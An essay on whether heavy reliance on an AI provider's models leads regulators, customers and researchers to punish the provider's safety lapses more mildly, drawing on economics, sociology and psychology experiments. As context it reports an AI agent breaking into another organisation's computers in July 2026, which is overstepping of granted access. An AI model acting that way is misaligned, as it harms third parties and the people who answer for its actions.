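# Does the usefulness of an AI provider shield it from sanction?

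## What usefulness, dependence and sanction mean here

A small number of companies develop the AI models that governments, businesses and universities now use in their daily work. When one of those models causes harm, the people who could punish its developer are often its customers. They may respond more mildly than they would to a company whose product they could do without. Evidence on whether they do, and on what ends the leniency, comes from psychology, research on corporate scandals, enforcement records and a series of incidents involving AI systems in 2026.

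Suppose that a national regulator, an insurance company and a university laboratory all use models from the same company, and that an AI agent running on one of those models breaks into a fourth organisation's computers. (Something similar happened in July 2026 to Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data.) The regulator can open an investigation, but its staff use the model to search and draft documents. The insurer can cancel its contract, but it would have to rebuild the way it handles claims. The laboratory can switch to another model and protest in public, but it has run two years of experiments on this one, and switching would spoil the comparison between old and new results. The prospect of losing the model can influence each organisation's decision even if nobody there is corrupt or aware of a conflict.

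A provider is a company that develops an AI model and supplies it to others. A safety lapse is a provider's failure to prevent, contain or disclose harm or serious risk from its systems, so both the break-in and a month of silence about it count. A sanction is any disadvantage that someone imposes in response to conduct, such as a legal penalty, exclusion from contracts or markets, lost customers, or public censure by peers. This is broader than the legal sense because the insurer and the laboratory can hurt the provider without having legal power over it. A cut-off is a sanction that stops a provider from selling or a customer from buying. The difference between a cut-off and a fine matters here because a regulator can fine its own supplier and keep using the product, but loses it by banning the supplier.

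Providers can also be sanctioned without any lapse. The US government blacklisted Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, after a dispute over the terms on which the government could use them. When officials punish a company for refusing terms, observers learn little about how those officials would treat a safety failure.

### Useful products that are easy to replace

Usefulness is the value a user gets from a product. Dependence is what the user would lose if the provider withdrew the product, given the substitutes available. That loss includes the switching cost, which is the time, money and performance lost in moving to another supplier.

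If a product is worth V a year to a user, the best substitute is worth S a year, and switching costs C, then withdrawal costs the user V − S + C in the first year. The loss can't exceed V, because the user can go without either product. Suppose the insurer gets $1 million a year from its model, could get $950,000 from a rival's, and would spend $100,000 on switching. Its dependence is $150,000 in the first year and $50,000 a year after that. If there were no rival, its dependence would be the full $1 million, although the product would be just as useful.

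A product can be very useful even if people depend little on any one provider of it. Most people, for example, would lose a great deal without web search but rather little without Google. Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers used online choice experiments to estimate how much money people would accept to give up digital services. The median user would need $17,530 to go without search engines for a year, MIT Sloan reported, against $8,414 for email and $3,648 for digital maps. By that measure, few products are more useful than search. In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) tested how attached people are to a particular search engine. Only 1.1% of Google users changed their default when simply given the choice. When offered $10 to use Microsoft's Bing, 58% switched, and 33% of those stayed with it, according to MediaPost's *Would you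 switch from Google to Bing for a price*. The two sums are not strictly comparable, because the $10 was for a trial and the $17,530 for a year, but that difference is far too small to explain the gap.

In the same experiment, Google users who tried Bing came away with a better opinion of it, so they had been overestimating what they would lose by switching. A regulator or a customer acts on the loss it expects, which can be much larger than the loss it would suffer. Staying with a provider therefore doesn't show dependence. The 1.1% figure on its own would have wrongly suggested that almost nobody could do without Google.

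AI models seem to be moderately hard to replace. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) lists what makes switching difficult: chat history and the personalisation based on it, the connections and access permissions that link a model to a company's data, integrations with other software, and the libraries of prompts and tests that staff have tuned to one model. A large enough price difference can outweigh these obstacles. The startup Lindy, for example, reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek, a cheaper Chinese model.

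Businesses probably add AI providers more readily than they drop them, which would explain two findings that seem to conflict. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) found that only 11% of enterprise teams changed model provider in a year, while 66% upgraded to a newer model from a provider they already had. Yet Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026), which draws on the spending of companies that use Ramp's payment platform, found that 43% of Anthropic's customers had come from another AI vendor. It also found that 52% of the businesses buying from Anthropic or OpenAI bought from both. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) found that software applications on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, also commonly used several models at once. A business that already runs two models has done much of the work of switching, so it depends less on either one even if it has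 never dropped a provider.

Occasionally a government withdraws a product, which shows directly how much its users depended on it. Italy banned ChatGPT in the spring of 2023, and *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) used the sudden ban to measure the effect on the output of programmers on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The effect shrank within days. Programmers had ways round the ban, and *Beyond Code* (2025), which studied the same episode, had to check for several of them: rival chatbots, the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, and virtual private networks, which hide a user's location. But the ban only removed a chatbot, and a firm that has handed whole workflows to AI agents would probably take longer to recover from losing them.

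### Four points at which dependence could act

No one can punish a lapse until someone finds it. Regulators choose which companies to inspect, customers choose whether to audit a supplier, and researchers choose whose model to probe for dangerous behaviour. People who would rather not find a problem can look elsewhere, and this leniency leaves no trace because the lapse is never recorded. AI providers also hold most of the relevant information. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, a 2026 paper on the political economy of responsible AI, notes that the European Union's AI Act relies heavily on vendors' assessments of their own systems.

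Dependence could affect whether anyone responds to a known lapse. For example, the insurer reads about the break-in and still renews the contract. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) presents a formal model of this situation, in which switching costs weaken the recourse a buyer gets from monitoring its vendor. If leaving is too expensive, a buyer who detects a fault has little to threaten the vendor with, so the vendor has less reason to fix it.

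Responses also differ in severity. A provider may receive a warning when a fine was available, or a fine when a cut-off was available. Researchers can study severity most easily because penalties have amounts and dates. Finally, responses differ in duration. An agency may publicly suspend a supplier and restore it four months later, or customers may leave in anger and gradually return. Researchers who measure the response only in the first week will miss these reversals.

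Leniency at one stage can hide leniency at another. If a regulator quietly drops every borderline case against a provider it needs and pursues only the flagrant ones, the average fine in its published cases against that provider will be high. A researcher who compares only fines will conclude that the regulator is especially hard on the provider.

### Why a mild response proves little

The shield effect is how much lighter a sanction is because the sanctioner depends on the provider. Measuring it exactly would require knowing how the same regulator would have responded to the same lapse if it had not needed the product, which nobody ever observes.

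People see a regulator close its file on the break-in with a letter. Dependence on the provider might explain the letter, but so might a gap in the law, if no statute makes a provider answerable for what an agent does while a customer is using it. The agent may also have copied nothing of value, or investigators may have been unable to establish that anyone at the provider knew of the risk. For any of these last three reasons, a regulator that did not depend on the provider would have sent the same letter.

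Useful providers also differ from other companies in ways that affect punishment independently of their usefulness. They tend to be large and rich, and a rich company can afford lawyers who weaken a case over time. A company with hundreds of millions of users will have more incidents than one with a few thousand, even if it takes more care. Journalists and researchers also watch it more closely, so more of its lapses come to light. A simple comparison between famous and obscure providers could therefore err in either direction, because wealth tends to make the record look lenient and scrutiny tends to make it look harsh.

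The sanctioner's trust in a provider may come before its dependence. The insurer perhaps chose this provider for its careful record, and gives it the benefit of the doubt now for the same reason. Its leniency would then be a response to the provider's reliability rather than to its own dependence. A customer who relies heavily on a model is also hurt most by a lapse, which gives it a reason to punish harder. That anger could hide a real shield effect.

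A fair comparison needs similar lapses by providers on whom the sanctioner depends to different degrees. Ideally, one regulator would apply one statute to two break-ins that did about the same damage, and the regulator's own office would run on the first provider's model and have no dealings with the second. Such pairs are rare, so it is more practical to follow one sanctioner over time as its alternatives change. In August 2026, for example, the US Defense Department added Grok and ChatGPT to an internal portal that also carries Google's Gemini. Each addition reduces what the department would lose by dropping any one of the three, while the law and most of the officials stay the same. If the department then treated comparable lapses more harshly, dependence would explain that change much better than it explains one mild letter. Laboratory experiments can go further and assign dependence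 at random, but they use small stakes and invented wrongdoers.

### Who depends on AI providers in late 2026

The Defense Department's portal, GenAI.mil, is the largest case in government for which officials have given numbers. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) quotes a senior official's estimate that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel have used it and that about half a million do so nearly every day. Roughly 80,000 people in the department used generative AI when the second Trump administration began. The current total is uncertain, because *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026), published a day later, reports a top official's figure that conflicts with this estimate. The official inventory of AI uses across 56 federal agencies grew from 1,757 entries in 2024 to 3,611 in 2025, of which agencies had deployed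 or piloted 1,818, according to *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (Global Government Forum, 2026). Some entries may be chatbots that agencies could easily do without.

Estimates of the share of businesses using AI range from a quarter to nearly nine in ten. Benaich (2026), in *AI adoption in 2026*, attributes the range to what each survey counts. The consultancy McKinsey asks respondents worldwide whether their organisation regularly uses AI anywhere, and nearly nine in ten say yes. Over a third of its respondents work at organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue. The US Census Bureau asks a representative sample of American businesses about their AI use in the previous two weeks. In late September and early October 2026, 24.6% reported using it, as charted in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. For firms with 250 or more employees, Willison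 (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, calculates an average of 40.7% over recent surveys.

Payments are slightly better evidence of dependence than survey answers are. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that in October 2026, 56.8% of the American businesses on Ramp's platform paid for AI, 44.8% paid Anthropic and 40.6% paid OpenAI. One per cent of these businesses supply 80% of the revenue that the two companies earn from the group. Firms in that top one per cent spend a median of $10,200 per employee per month, against $16.32 at the median firm, and most of them are venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services. Elsewhere, use is often shallow, or was until recently. Early in 2026, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm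 Data on AI*. They found that 69% of firms used AI, but nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. A business that sees no such effect could drop its provider and lose little, so dependence is a poor explanation if it stays after the provider's lapse.

Researchers depend on AI providers partly for the ability to check their own past work. In *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026) identified every model used in 74,029 papers on the computer processing of language. Of the papers published since 2023, 47.8% used a closed model, one that outsiders can reach only through a company's service, from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. OpenAI's models appeared in 95% of these papers. Providers retire such models quickly. By June 2026, a third of the papers that used these closed models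 relied on at least one that its maker had already shut down, and for 1,348 papers every such model was gone. A newer model may work well for new experiments, but researchers cannot use it to repeat an experiment that relied on a retired model.

In the same period, 53.6% of papers in the field used at least one open-weight model, an alternative that researchers can download and keep whatever happens to the company that made it. Researchers outside computer science depend even less on any one provider. The publisher Springer Nature surveyed 10,480 researchers in March 2026 and reported, in *Early-career researchers lead shift towards AI-first discovery in research workflows* (2026), that nearly half often used AI to gather information or edit text. Only 11% had institutional funding for their main tool. Most used free versions or paid for the tool themselves, so they, rather than their universities,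 decide whether to drop a provider.

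## Why dependence might weaken punishment, in theory

Banning a provider's product prevents whatever further harm the product would have done, and it gives this provider and others a reason to be more careful. It also disrupts the work of everyone who uses the product, possibly including the regulator's own staff. A ban is worthwhile if the harm avoided and the deterrence together outweigh the disruption. It should also do better than milder sanctions, because a regulator that can't justify a ban can usually still impose a fine.

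### When a ban is worth its cost

In this invented example, a product is worth 10 a month to its users, who would keep using it for another 24 months if it were not banned. After a safety lapse, a regulator can either ban the product or fine the provider. The ban brings benefits of 70 before subtracting the disruption to users, and the fine brings a net benefit of 5. After a ban, users lose 10 a month until a substitute worth 8 a month arrives, then 2 a month for the rest of the 24 months.

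If the substitute arrives after six months, users lose 60 while they wait and 36 over the remaining 18 months. The total loss of 96 exceeds the ban's benefits, so the regulator imposes a fine. If the substitute arrives after one month, users lose 10 and then 46, for a total of only 56. The ban now has a net benefit of 14, against 5 for the fine, so the regulator cuts the provider off. The lapse and the product's usefulness are the same in both cases.

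The seriousness of the lapse matters too. The regulator prefers a ban when its benefits exceed 61 if a substitute is one month away, or 101 if it is six months away. Dependence therefore protects the provider only when the lapse is of intermediate seriousness, because a minor lapse would never have led to a ban and a very grave one leads to a ban regardless.

Leniency of this kind can be reasonable, since a regulator ought to care if a hospital loses a tool it relies on. But the regulator may overestimate the loss, as Google's users did in the experiment by Allcott and colleagues, or give too much weight to inconvenience to its own office. Officials also have a personal reason to avoid bans, because people will complain to them about the disruption at once, while nobody can point to the harm a ban prevented.

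### Power over those who need you

Sociologists have a standard account of how being needed gives someone power. Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, held that one party depends on another more when it wants what the other provides more, and less when it can more easily get the same thing elsewhere. Emerson equated A's power over B with B's dependence on A, and defined power as the resistance A could overcome in B. A provider can therefore have power over a regulator without ever using it.

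Dependence is usually mutual. A provider may need a government's contracts or access to a national market. Emerson argues that two equal dependences don't cancel out, because each side keeps its power over the other. A regulator whose staff rely on one company's model may well be the stronger party if it can exclude that company from a large market.

Emerson also thought that people who keep giving way to a stronger party tend to change their values so that giving way hurts less. Officials who use a model every day might come to believe that a break-in is less serious, and so be lenient without feeling that they had yielded.

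The theory fits punishment imperfectly, however. A provider that is needed has power if it can withhold its product, but a fined provider will rarely stop selling to the government that fined it, because it would lose that revenue too. Supply is usually in danger only if the government itself orders a ban. Dependence should therefore protect a provider much better from bans than from fines.

Small countries may be an exception. All fifty of the top-ranked foundation models, the general-purpose models that developers build products on, come from the United States and China, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). Almost every other state gets its most advanced AI through foreign companies' services, so its access depends on those companies' commercial decisions and on foreign governments' rules, such as the US export order of June 2026. A provider could lose little by leaving one small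 market over a fine, so its threat to leave would be fairly believable.

### Customers who cannot easily leave

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people can respond to an organisation that is getting worse by leaving (exit) or by staying and complaining (voice). Managers have more reason to listen to a complaint from someone who might leave. Gehlbach's *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice* turned this into a game in which leaving causes losses that the leadership can prevent by changing its policy. Those who have a voice in the policy get a share of what both sides save when nobody leaves. A customer who would lose too much by leaving therefore has little to bargain with.

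This explains an insurance company's position better than a regulator's, because a regulator can fine a provider without ever having been its customer. Hirschman also recognised that people who can't leave have more reason to complain, because it is all they can do. Dependent customers may therefore complain a lot without changing much.

Even customers who could afford to leave may wait for others to go first. Suppose that 1,000 businesses use a provider whose agents have broken into other companies' systems. Leaving would cost each business $100,000. If at least 300 left, the provider would change its practices, and the lower risk of break-ins would be worth $150,000 to each of the 1,000. Those that left would each gain $50,000 overall, while those that stayed would each gain the full $150,000. A business affects the outcome only if exactly 299 others leave, so it does better by staying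 unless it thinks the chance of that is above two in three. If all the businesses reason this way, none of them will leave.

Large customers have less excuse to wait for others to act, because a provider would notice the loss of any one of them. If a few of the heaviest spenders in Kharazian's data left together, that might be enough to punish the provider. But these customers have probably built the most on the models, so leaving would be unusually expensive for them.

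### Officials who need companies to invest

Governments may defer even to companies whose products their officials don't use. The political scientist Charles Lindblom made this argument in *Politics and Markets* (1977), which Blokland summarises in detail in *Politics is no Match for Business*. A government's survival depends on jobs, prices and growth, which company managers largely control in a market economy. The government can't order them to invest, so it has to offer inducements. Officials who understand this accommodate business without being bribed or threatened. In a later article, which Farrelly describes in *Lindblom on The Market As Prison* (2007), Lindblom added that many reforms bring on their own punishment through unemployment or a sluggish economy, and politicians don't propose them because they expect this.

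If Lindblom was right, some leniency begins before any lapse, when legislators decide not to write certain laws. A lapse that goes unpunished because no law covers it may still result from dependence, if legislators held back because the government needed the industry.

Blokland's example is Tesla's car factory in Brandenburg, a German state of about 2.5 million people, where the company planned to employ 12,000 initially. The state's economy minister was so enthusiastic that he tweeted photographs of the site he had taken from a plane. Yet environmental tests and public appeals delayed the final building permit, and production planned for July 2021 had not begun at the start of 2022. Lindblom never held that companies always get their way.

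Lindblom's theory applies less well to one company than to an industry. A tax on every provider might well reduce investment. But if a regulator bans a single provider, rivals can take over its customers and hire its engineers, which means much of the investment will move rather than disappear. The theory therefore gives more reason to expect weak laws on AI than a light penalty for one developer's lapse.

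Lobbying is a separate cause of leniency. *The Closing Window* (2026) predicts that AI companies will lobby against restraint and perhaps use their own systems to sway public opinion. It cites a case in which an AI company apparently funded an AI-generated news site that attacked critics. Companies can use these tactics whether or not anyone depends on their products, so any leniency they win this way isn't part of the shield effect.

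### Users who side with the provider

Culpepper and Thelen (2020), in *Are We All Amazon Primed?*, argue that politicians hesitate to regulate Google and Facebook because consumers have built these services into their daily lives, and politicians expect trouble from voters if they interfere. Fear of losing jobs or investment probably isn't the reason, since the two companies employ relatively few people and nobody expects them to stop investing in their platforms because of an unwelcome law. Culpepper and Thelen call this influence platform power. It requires many people who use the service directly, see regulation as a threat to it, and vote where politicians would impose the rules.

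Uber and Airbnb show why it matters where a company's customers vote. When American cities proposed unwelcome rules, Uber often added a tab to its app that let passengers object to the city government. Most Airbnb guests live outside the cities they visit, so they could do little to help the company against the hotel unions and tenants who opposed it in New York. Airbnb later took its case against Barcelona and Paris to the European Union, where many more of its customers are voters.

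It is less clear that users dislike regulation. Culpepper and Thelen admit that they are simplifying, because consumers have no obvious reason to oppose a rule that leaves the service as convenient as before. They defend the assumption with research in which people say they value privacy but give it up for slightly lower prices, and with a 2018 Pew Research Center survey in which 56% of Americans wanted technology companies to restrict false information online and only 39% wanted the government to. The survey shows more trust in companies than in government, but it doesn't show that anyone would vote against a politician for fining Facebook. A rule that requires providers to test their models before release doesn't take away anyone's chatbot either, so platform power, too, should protect a provider mainly from a ban.

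Users can also turn against a platform. Culpepper and Thelen expect this when an issue sets users' interests against the company's or leads people to think as citizens rather than consumers. In 2013 Edward Snowden revealed that American and British intelligence agencies were collecting data through the big platforms, and the public anger helped strengthen the European Union's data protection law. In Denmark, opponents of Uber made taxation the issue. A trade union's comic videos about a driver who undermined the welfare state drew 2.4 million views in a country of 5.7 million people. *In the Metaverse, Politicians Can Hear You Scream* (Culpepper, Lee and Shandler, 2026) studies corporate scandals as events that can build public support for regulating technology companies.

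Some wrongs are less likely to have this effect. Culpepper and Thelen doubt that Amazon's customers will mobilise against harsh conditions in its delivery operation, because they would have to accept part of the blame for wanting cheap, fast delivery. An AI agent that breaks into another company's computers may be similar, because the provider's users benefit from capable agents while somebody else suffers the damage. A leak of the users' own conversations would probably reduce their support for the provider more.

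Courts and regulators are less exposed to voters, and Culpepper and Thelen consider them the biggest threat to platform power. When Facebook wanted to offer Indians a free but restricted internet service, it spent $45 million on publicity and urged users to write to the telecommunications regulator. The regulator complained that Facebook was turning the consultation into an opinion poll, and in February 2016 it ruled against the company.

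### Threats that a provider does not believe

A provider decides how careful to be before any lapse, and it can often predict how the regulator will respond to one. Suppose, in the same invented units as before, that thorough testing would cost 20 and prevent the lapse, while a fine would cost 15 and a ban 200. If the provider expects a ban, testing is worthwhile whenever the chance of a lapse without it is above one in ten. But if the nearest substitute is six months away, the provider knows that the regulator will prefer a fine. Testing would then cost more than the penalty, so the provider skips it. The regulator can announce that every lapse will lead to a ban, but the provider has no reason to believe it.

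The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott argued in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) that a policymaker who always chooses the best action for the present situation can get worse results overall, because people adapt their behaviour to the choices they expect. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* illustrates this with floods. After a flood, it is desirable to help people who have lost their homes. People know this, so they don't believe a government that promises not to help next time. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) applies the same reasoning to AI and argues that governments can't credibly promise not to rescue a company that is critical to the wider economy. It adds that help can take forms other than bailing out an insolvent company. Waiving a penalty could presumably serve the same purpose.

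A binding statute can make the threat believable by taking the decision away from the officials who would have to deal with the disruption. In the United States, Section 889 of the 2019 National Defense Authorization Act limits what the government may buy from certain Chinese companies. *Can Government of and by API Still Be Government 'for the People'?* (Goodwin and Salem, 2026) cites it as a precedent for binding rules on the military's purchases of AI. Such a law deters much less if it allows easy waivers, or if providers expect the legislature to amend it under pressure. Applying it can also harm the public. In the example with the six-month wait, a compulsory ban leaves the public 26 worse off, while a fine would have left it 5 better off. The law is worth having only if it prevents enough lapses to make up for that difference.

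A backup supplier reduces the loss from a ban. If it shortens the wait for a replacement from six months to one, the regulator will want to ban the product after a lapse, and the provider can foresee this. The backup raises the best result available after a lapse from 5 to 14, a gain of 9. A standby fee of half a unit a month, or 12 over the two years, would exceed that gain even if a lapse were certain. The better reason to pay the fee is that a provider that believes the threat will do the testing. Goodwin and Salem want the government to develop AI tools with its own staff, which could give it a backup of this kind.

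### Why dependence might lead to harsher treatment

People depend heavily on electricity, and governments regulate power companies closely. Culpepper and Thelen explain that customers without an alternative fear that the supplier will raise prices, and they want the state to prevent it. Users of popular platforms feel goodwill instead, because the service seems to have freed them from high prices or inconvenience. AI providers might lose that goodwill if they raised prices sharply once customers could not easily leave.

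Dependence can also increase the damage from a lapse, and so the benefit of punishing it. If twice as many organisations use a model, a ban disrupts twice as many, but a dangerous fault in the model may also do twice as much harm. Wide use alone therefore needn't make a ban less attractive. A lack of substitutes should lead to leniency more reliably than wide use does, because it makes a ban more disruptive without making a break-in at another company more harmful. The exception is a lapse that takes the product itself out of service, because users without a substitute also suffer more from the outage.

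A disaster could make a government harsher. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* notes that American nuclear operators set up an effective body to regulate themselves only after the Three Mile Island accident. It treats a regulatory backlash and a bailout as partly exclusive, so expecting a backlash after an AI disaster is a reason to think a bailout less likely. But a government can regulate a company strictly and still protect its service from being cut off. For example, governments inspect electricity companies and limit their prices while keeping the power on.

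A government might also punish a provider because it resents the dependence. In Emerson's theory, an unequal relationship is unstable because the stronger side tends to use its power and the weaker side looks for ways to reduce that power. The weaker side can learn to want the product less, find other suppliers or join forces with others in the same position. It can also give the stronger side status or money it would be sorry to lose. Punishment isn't on Emerson's list, but a government could use it to warn all its suppliers against exploiting their position.

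The US Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic fits this explanation to some extent. Anthropic refused to let the department use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the department designated the company a "supply chain" risk, which would bar Pentagon contractors from doing business with it. The department was punishing Anthropic for refusing its terms, not for a safety lapse, but the case shows that a government may severely punish a provider whose product its own agencies are using.

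Dependence may have influenced how the government carried out the sanction. Federal agencies had six months to stop using Anthropic's products, and the administration later allowed continued use. Goodwin and Salem take the long phase-out as a sign that the government had no real security concern. But they point out that agencies widely use Palantir, Microsoft and Amazon products that run Claude, and that nobody can reliably identify software written with its help. Even an agency with a real security concern might therefore have needed the six months.

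## Experiments on how people judge wrongdoers they benefit from

A customer who keeps using a product after its maker has done wrong may have decided that the wrong was not very serious, or may condemn it and keep buying anyway. Emerson's idea that people change their values to make giving way less painful would predict the first response. Psychologists have studied both responses in experiments, usually by varying the kind of wrong or the arguments that participants read beforehand. Few experiments have varied how much participants need the wrongdoer, so most of the results are only indirect evidence about the shield effect.

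### Condemning the act and keeping the product

*Tip of the Hat, Wag of the Finger* (Bhattacharjee, Berman and Reed, 2013) introduced the term "moral decoupling" for judging someone's performance separately from their morality. A customer who decouples might say a chief executive behaved disgracefully but makes excellent phones. The alternative is moral rationalisation, in which people excuse the act itself, for example by blaming pressure or saying it did little harm.

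In the main test of the difference, 121 students, staff and local residents at the University of Pennsylvania first read three short statements. One group read arguments for keeping private conduct out of judgements about job performance, another read excuses for immoral behaviour, and a control group read about the importance of humour. Everyone then read about the admired head of an electronics company who had supported racist and sexist hiring policies.

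| Statements read beforehand | Likelihood of still buying (0–100) | Rating of his performance (1–7) | Rating of his immorality (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance is separate from morality | 75 | 5.82 | 6.22 |
| Excuses for immoral behaviour | 74 | 5.04 | 5.69 |
| Humour | 58 | 4.64 | 6.45 |

Both kinds of reasoning raised the likelihood of buying by about 16 points, but only the people who had read excuses thought significantly better of his conduct. A survey that asked only whether customers disapproved would have missed the other group's leniency. Similarly, if people denounce an AI provider but keep using its models, their denunciations are poor evidence that they are treating it severely.

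The experiment doesn't show how much the scandal hurt the company, because nobody read about a chief executive who had done nothing wrong. The researchers also supplied the reasoning, so people might not reason that way unprompted. To check this, they asked 62 others to choose the argument that best matched their own view of a politician or athlete who had broken the rules. Nearly two thirds chose a decoupling argument, although every option defended the wrongdoer. In another experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 213 people to defend a governor with one type of argument or the other. Those who decoupled found their case easier to justify, at 4.57 against 3.95 on a seven-point scale. Coders also rated 124 online comments about the golfer Tiger Woods after his adultery became public. Comments that separated his golf from his private life were more supportive of him, while excuses for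 his behaviour were only weakly related to support.

*Consumer Response to Unethical Corporate Behavior* (Haberstroh, Orth and colleagues, 2017) repeated the research with companies instead of public figures, in a different culture and with more realistic material. The results generally agreed with the original findings.

None of this establishes that people decouple because they need something. Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't vary how strongly participants wanted to support the wrongdoer, and they recommend that other researchers do so. They came closest in an early study in which 98 people read about an Olympic hockey champion who had beaten his wife. Some read that he was American and others that he was Russian, but his nationality made no difference to their answers. They also cite a 2009 working paper in which Neeru Paharia and Rohit Deshpandé found that consumers made more excuses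 for sweatshop labour when they strongly desired the product. That is closer to the case of an AI provider, but it is still evidence about usefulness rather than need, because consumers can usually buy a substitute.

### Wrongs that affect the product

People find it harder to decouple a wrong from a person's performance when the wrong is related to the work. Bhattacharjee and colleagues told 89 participants about a successful baseball player or a successful state governor who had either taken steroids or evaded taxes. Support for the baseball player was 4.62 out of 7 if he had evaded taxes and 3.19 if he had taken steroids. Support for the governor was 3.48 if he had evaded taxes and 4.85 if he had taken steroids. Participants were less willing to separate the relevant wrongs from performance, but they did not excuse them any less than the irrelevant ones.

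Relevance seems to matter about as much as seriousness, at least within the range tested. In the experiment with 213 people, support for the governor was 3.97 if the offence took place seven years before he took office and 3.28 if it was recent. It was 3.84 for tax evasion and 3.41 for taking bribes. A much more serious crime would presumably have made a larger difference.

Customers of the same AI provider could disagree about whether a lapse is relevant to them. If an agent breaks into another organisation's computers, an insurer that uses the agent to handle claims may worry that it will exceed its instructions in that work too. A laboratory that uses the underlying model to label text may see no connection with its own work. Some customers might take the break-in as a sign that the model is capable. The provider could therefore lose customers over a lapse that harms only outsiders, if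 the lapse makes those customers doubt the product.

### Approval of people one depends on

In 2011 Jojanneke van der Toorn, Tom Tyler and John Jost tested whether depending on an authority makes it seem more legitimate. Van der Toorn's summary, *the legitimation of inequality*, describes five studies. In the three field studies, which covered educational, political and legal settings, people who depended more on an authority also trusted it more and deferred to it more readily. The other two studies were experiments that varied dependence directly. Making participants more dependent led them to see the authority as more legitimate and comply more with additional requests. They also rated their outcomes as more favourable than less dependent participants did, although the outcomes were identical.

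This is the most direct experimental evidence that need can change judgement, but it concerns trust and deference rather than punishment for a wrong. *Legitimacy of Authority and Protest Actions in Response to Collective Disadvantages* (Blondé, Iacoviello and colleagues, 2021) partly fills that gap. In three experiments with 670 participants in total, people read about an imaginary workplace that put their group at a disadvantage. They were less inclined to protest if the disadvantage came from an authority they saw as legitimate. So if dependence makes an authority seem legitimate, it should also discourage protest. But the two links come from different sets of studies, and the link from dependence to legitimacy has not held up everywhere.

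Mazepus and van Leeuwen (2019), in *Fairness matters when responding to disasters*, found a small effect in the opposite direction. They asked 2,677 students in the Netherlands, France, Poland, Ukraine and Russia to imagine that a flood had struck their region and that the government was distributing aid. In one version, the flood had damaged their family's house and left them short of food, so they depended on the government's help. In the other, their family had lost only a car they used at weekends. Students who imagined depending on the government rated it as slightly less legitimate, at 3.74 against 3.97 on a seven-point scale. Fair distribution of the aid had a much larger effect, raising the rating from 3.41 to 4.31.

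Dependence lowered the government's legitimacy when the family received no aid, but made no difference when aid came. The authors acknowledge that their comparison was imperfect, because students who lost a car may have expected an insurer to pay for it. The dependent families had also suffered much more from the flood, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of dependence from that of greater loss. Still, the authors note that Mark Brandt's earlier analysis of large surveys also failed to find the predicted relation. They suggest that the relation may not exist, or may be specific to North America.

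Later work on powerlessness is similarly mixed. In a 2015 follow-up by Van der Toorn and a larger group, American workers who depended most on their supervisors financially were also the most likely to call them fair, according to Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB, 2015). This is a correlation, and workers with fair managers may feel safer relying on one job. Morinaga, Higashi and colleagues re-examined the follow-up in Japan in *A sense of power and system justification* (2019). They found that people who felt powerless tended to justify the social system, but so did people who felt powerful.

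Workers and flood victims are subject to the authority they judge, so the findings apply more naturally to a small business that relies on a large AI provider and has no say in its policies than to a regulator with authority over the provider it uses. But the flood experiment suggests that even such a business may resent its dependence if the provider lets it down.

### Colleagues who perform well and behave badly

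Employers and colleagues also have a practical reason to tolerate misconduct by someone who is good at the job. Quade, Greenbaum and Petrenko (2016), in *I don't want to be near you, unless…*, examined this in three field studies. They expected unethical behaviour to cause conflict with colleagues, who would then ostracise the offender, and high performance to weaken this effect. All three studies supported these predictions. The third collected its data at intervals and controlled for two other explanations, the employee's general negativity and the ethical climate at work.

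These studies were observational, because researchers can't randomly assign employees to perform well or act dishonestly. High performers may differ in other ways that protect them, such as having more influential friends at work or being better at hiding what they do.

Quade's later work shows that high performance can also worsen coworkers' reactions. According to the Keller Center's *The Risks of Ethical Behavior*, employees feel negative emotions towards a coworker they consider less ethical than themselves, and more strongly so when that coworker outperforms them. Baylor University's *Feelings of Ethical Superiority Can Lead to Workplace Ostracism, Social Undermining* links such comparisons to attempts to undermine or exclude the coworker.

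The two sets of results are compatible if people tolerate a high performer whose work benefits them and resent one who makes them look bad. A provider's customers benefit from its models, while its competitors lose business to it. One would then expect customers to judge a lapse more leniently than competitors would, even if both knew the same facts.

### Giving up on a useful tool after it errs

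Research on algorithm aversion appears to contradict the idea that usefulness protects a provider from sanction. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, found that people often abandon an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even if it makes fewer than they do. In their first study, 361 participants acted as admissions officers and predicted how well business students had done. Depending on their group, they first saw how accurate a statistical model's predictions were, how accurate their own were, both, or neither. They all then chose whether the model's predictions or their own would determine a cash bonus.

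The model was better in all five studies, and 83% of the participants who saw both sets of results saw it do better. Yet these participants were less likely to bet on it than people who had never seen it perform. In the first study, the difference is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.38, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. In another study, participants predicted which US states had the most departing airline passengers, and the model's error was about half theirs. A direct replication of that study with 1,036 people found the effect again, but the correlation was only about 0.15.

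People were more forgiving of their own errors than of the model's. In the first study, average confidence in the model was 3.04 out of 5 among participants who had seen no results and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's results. Seeing their own errors didn't significantly reduce participants' confidence in their own predictions.

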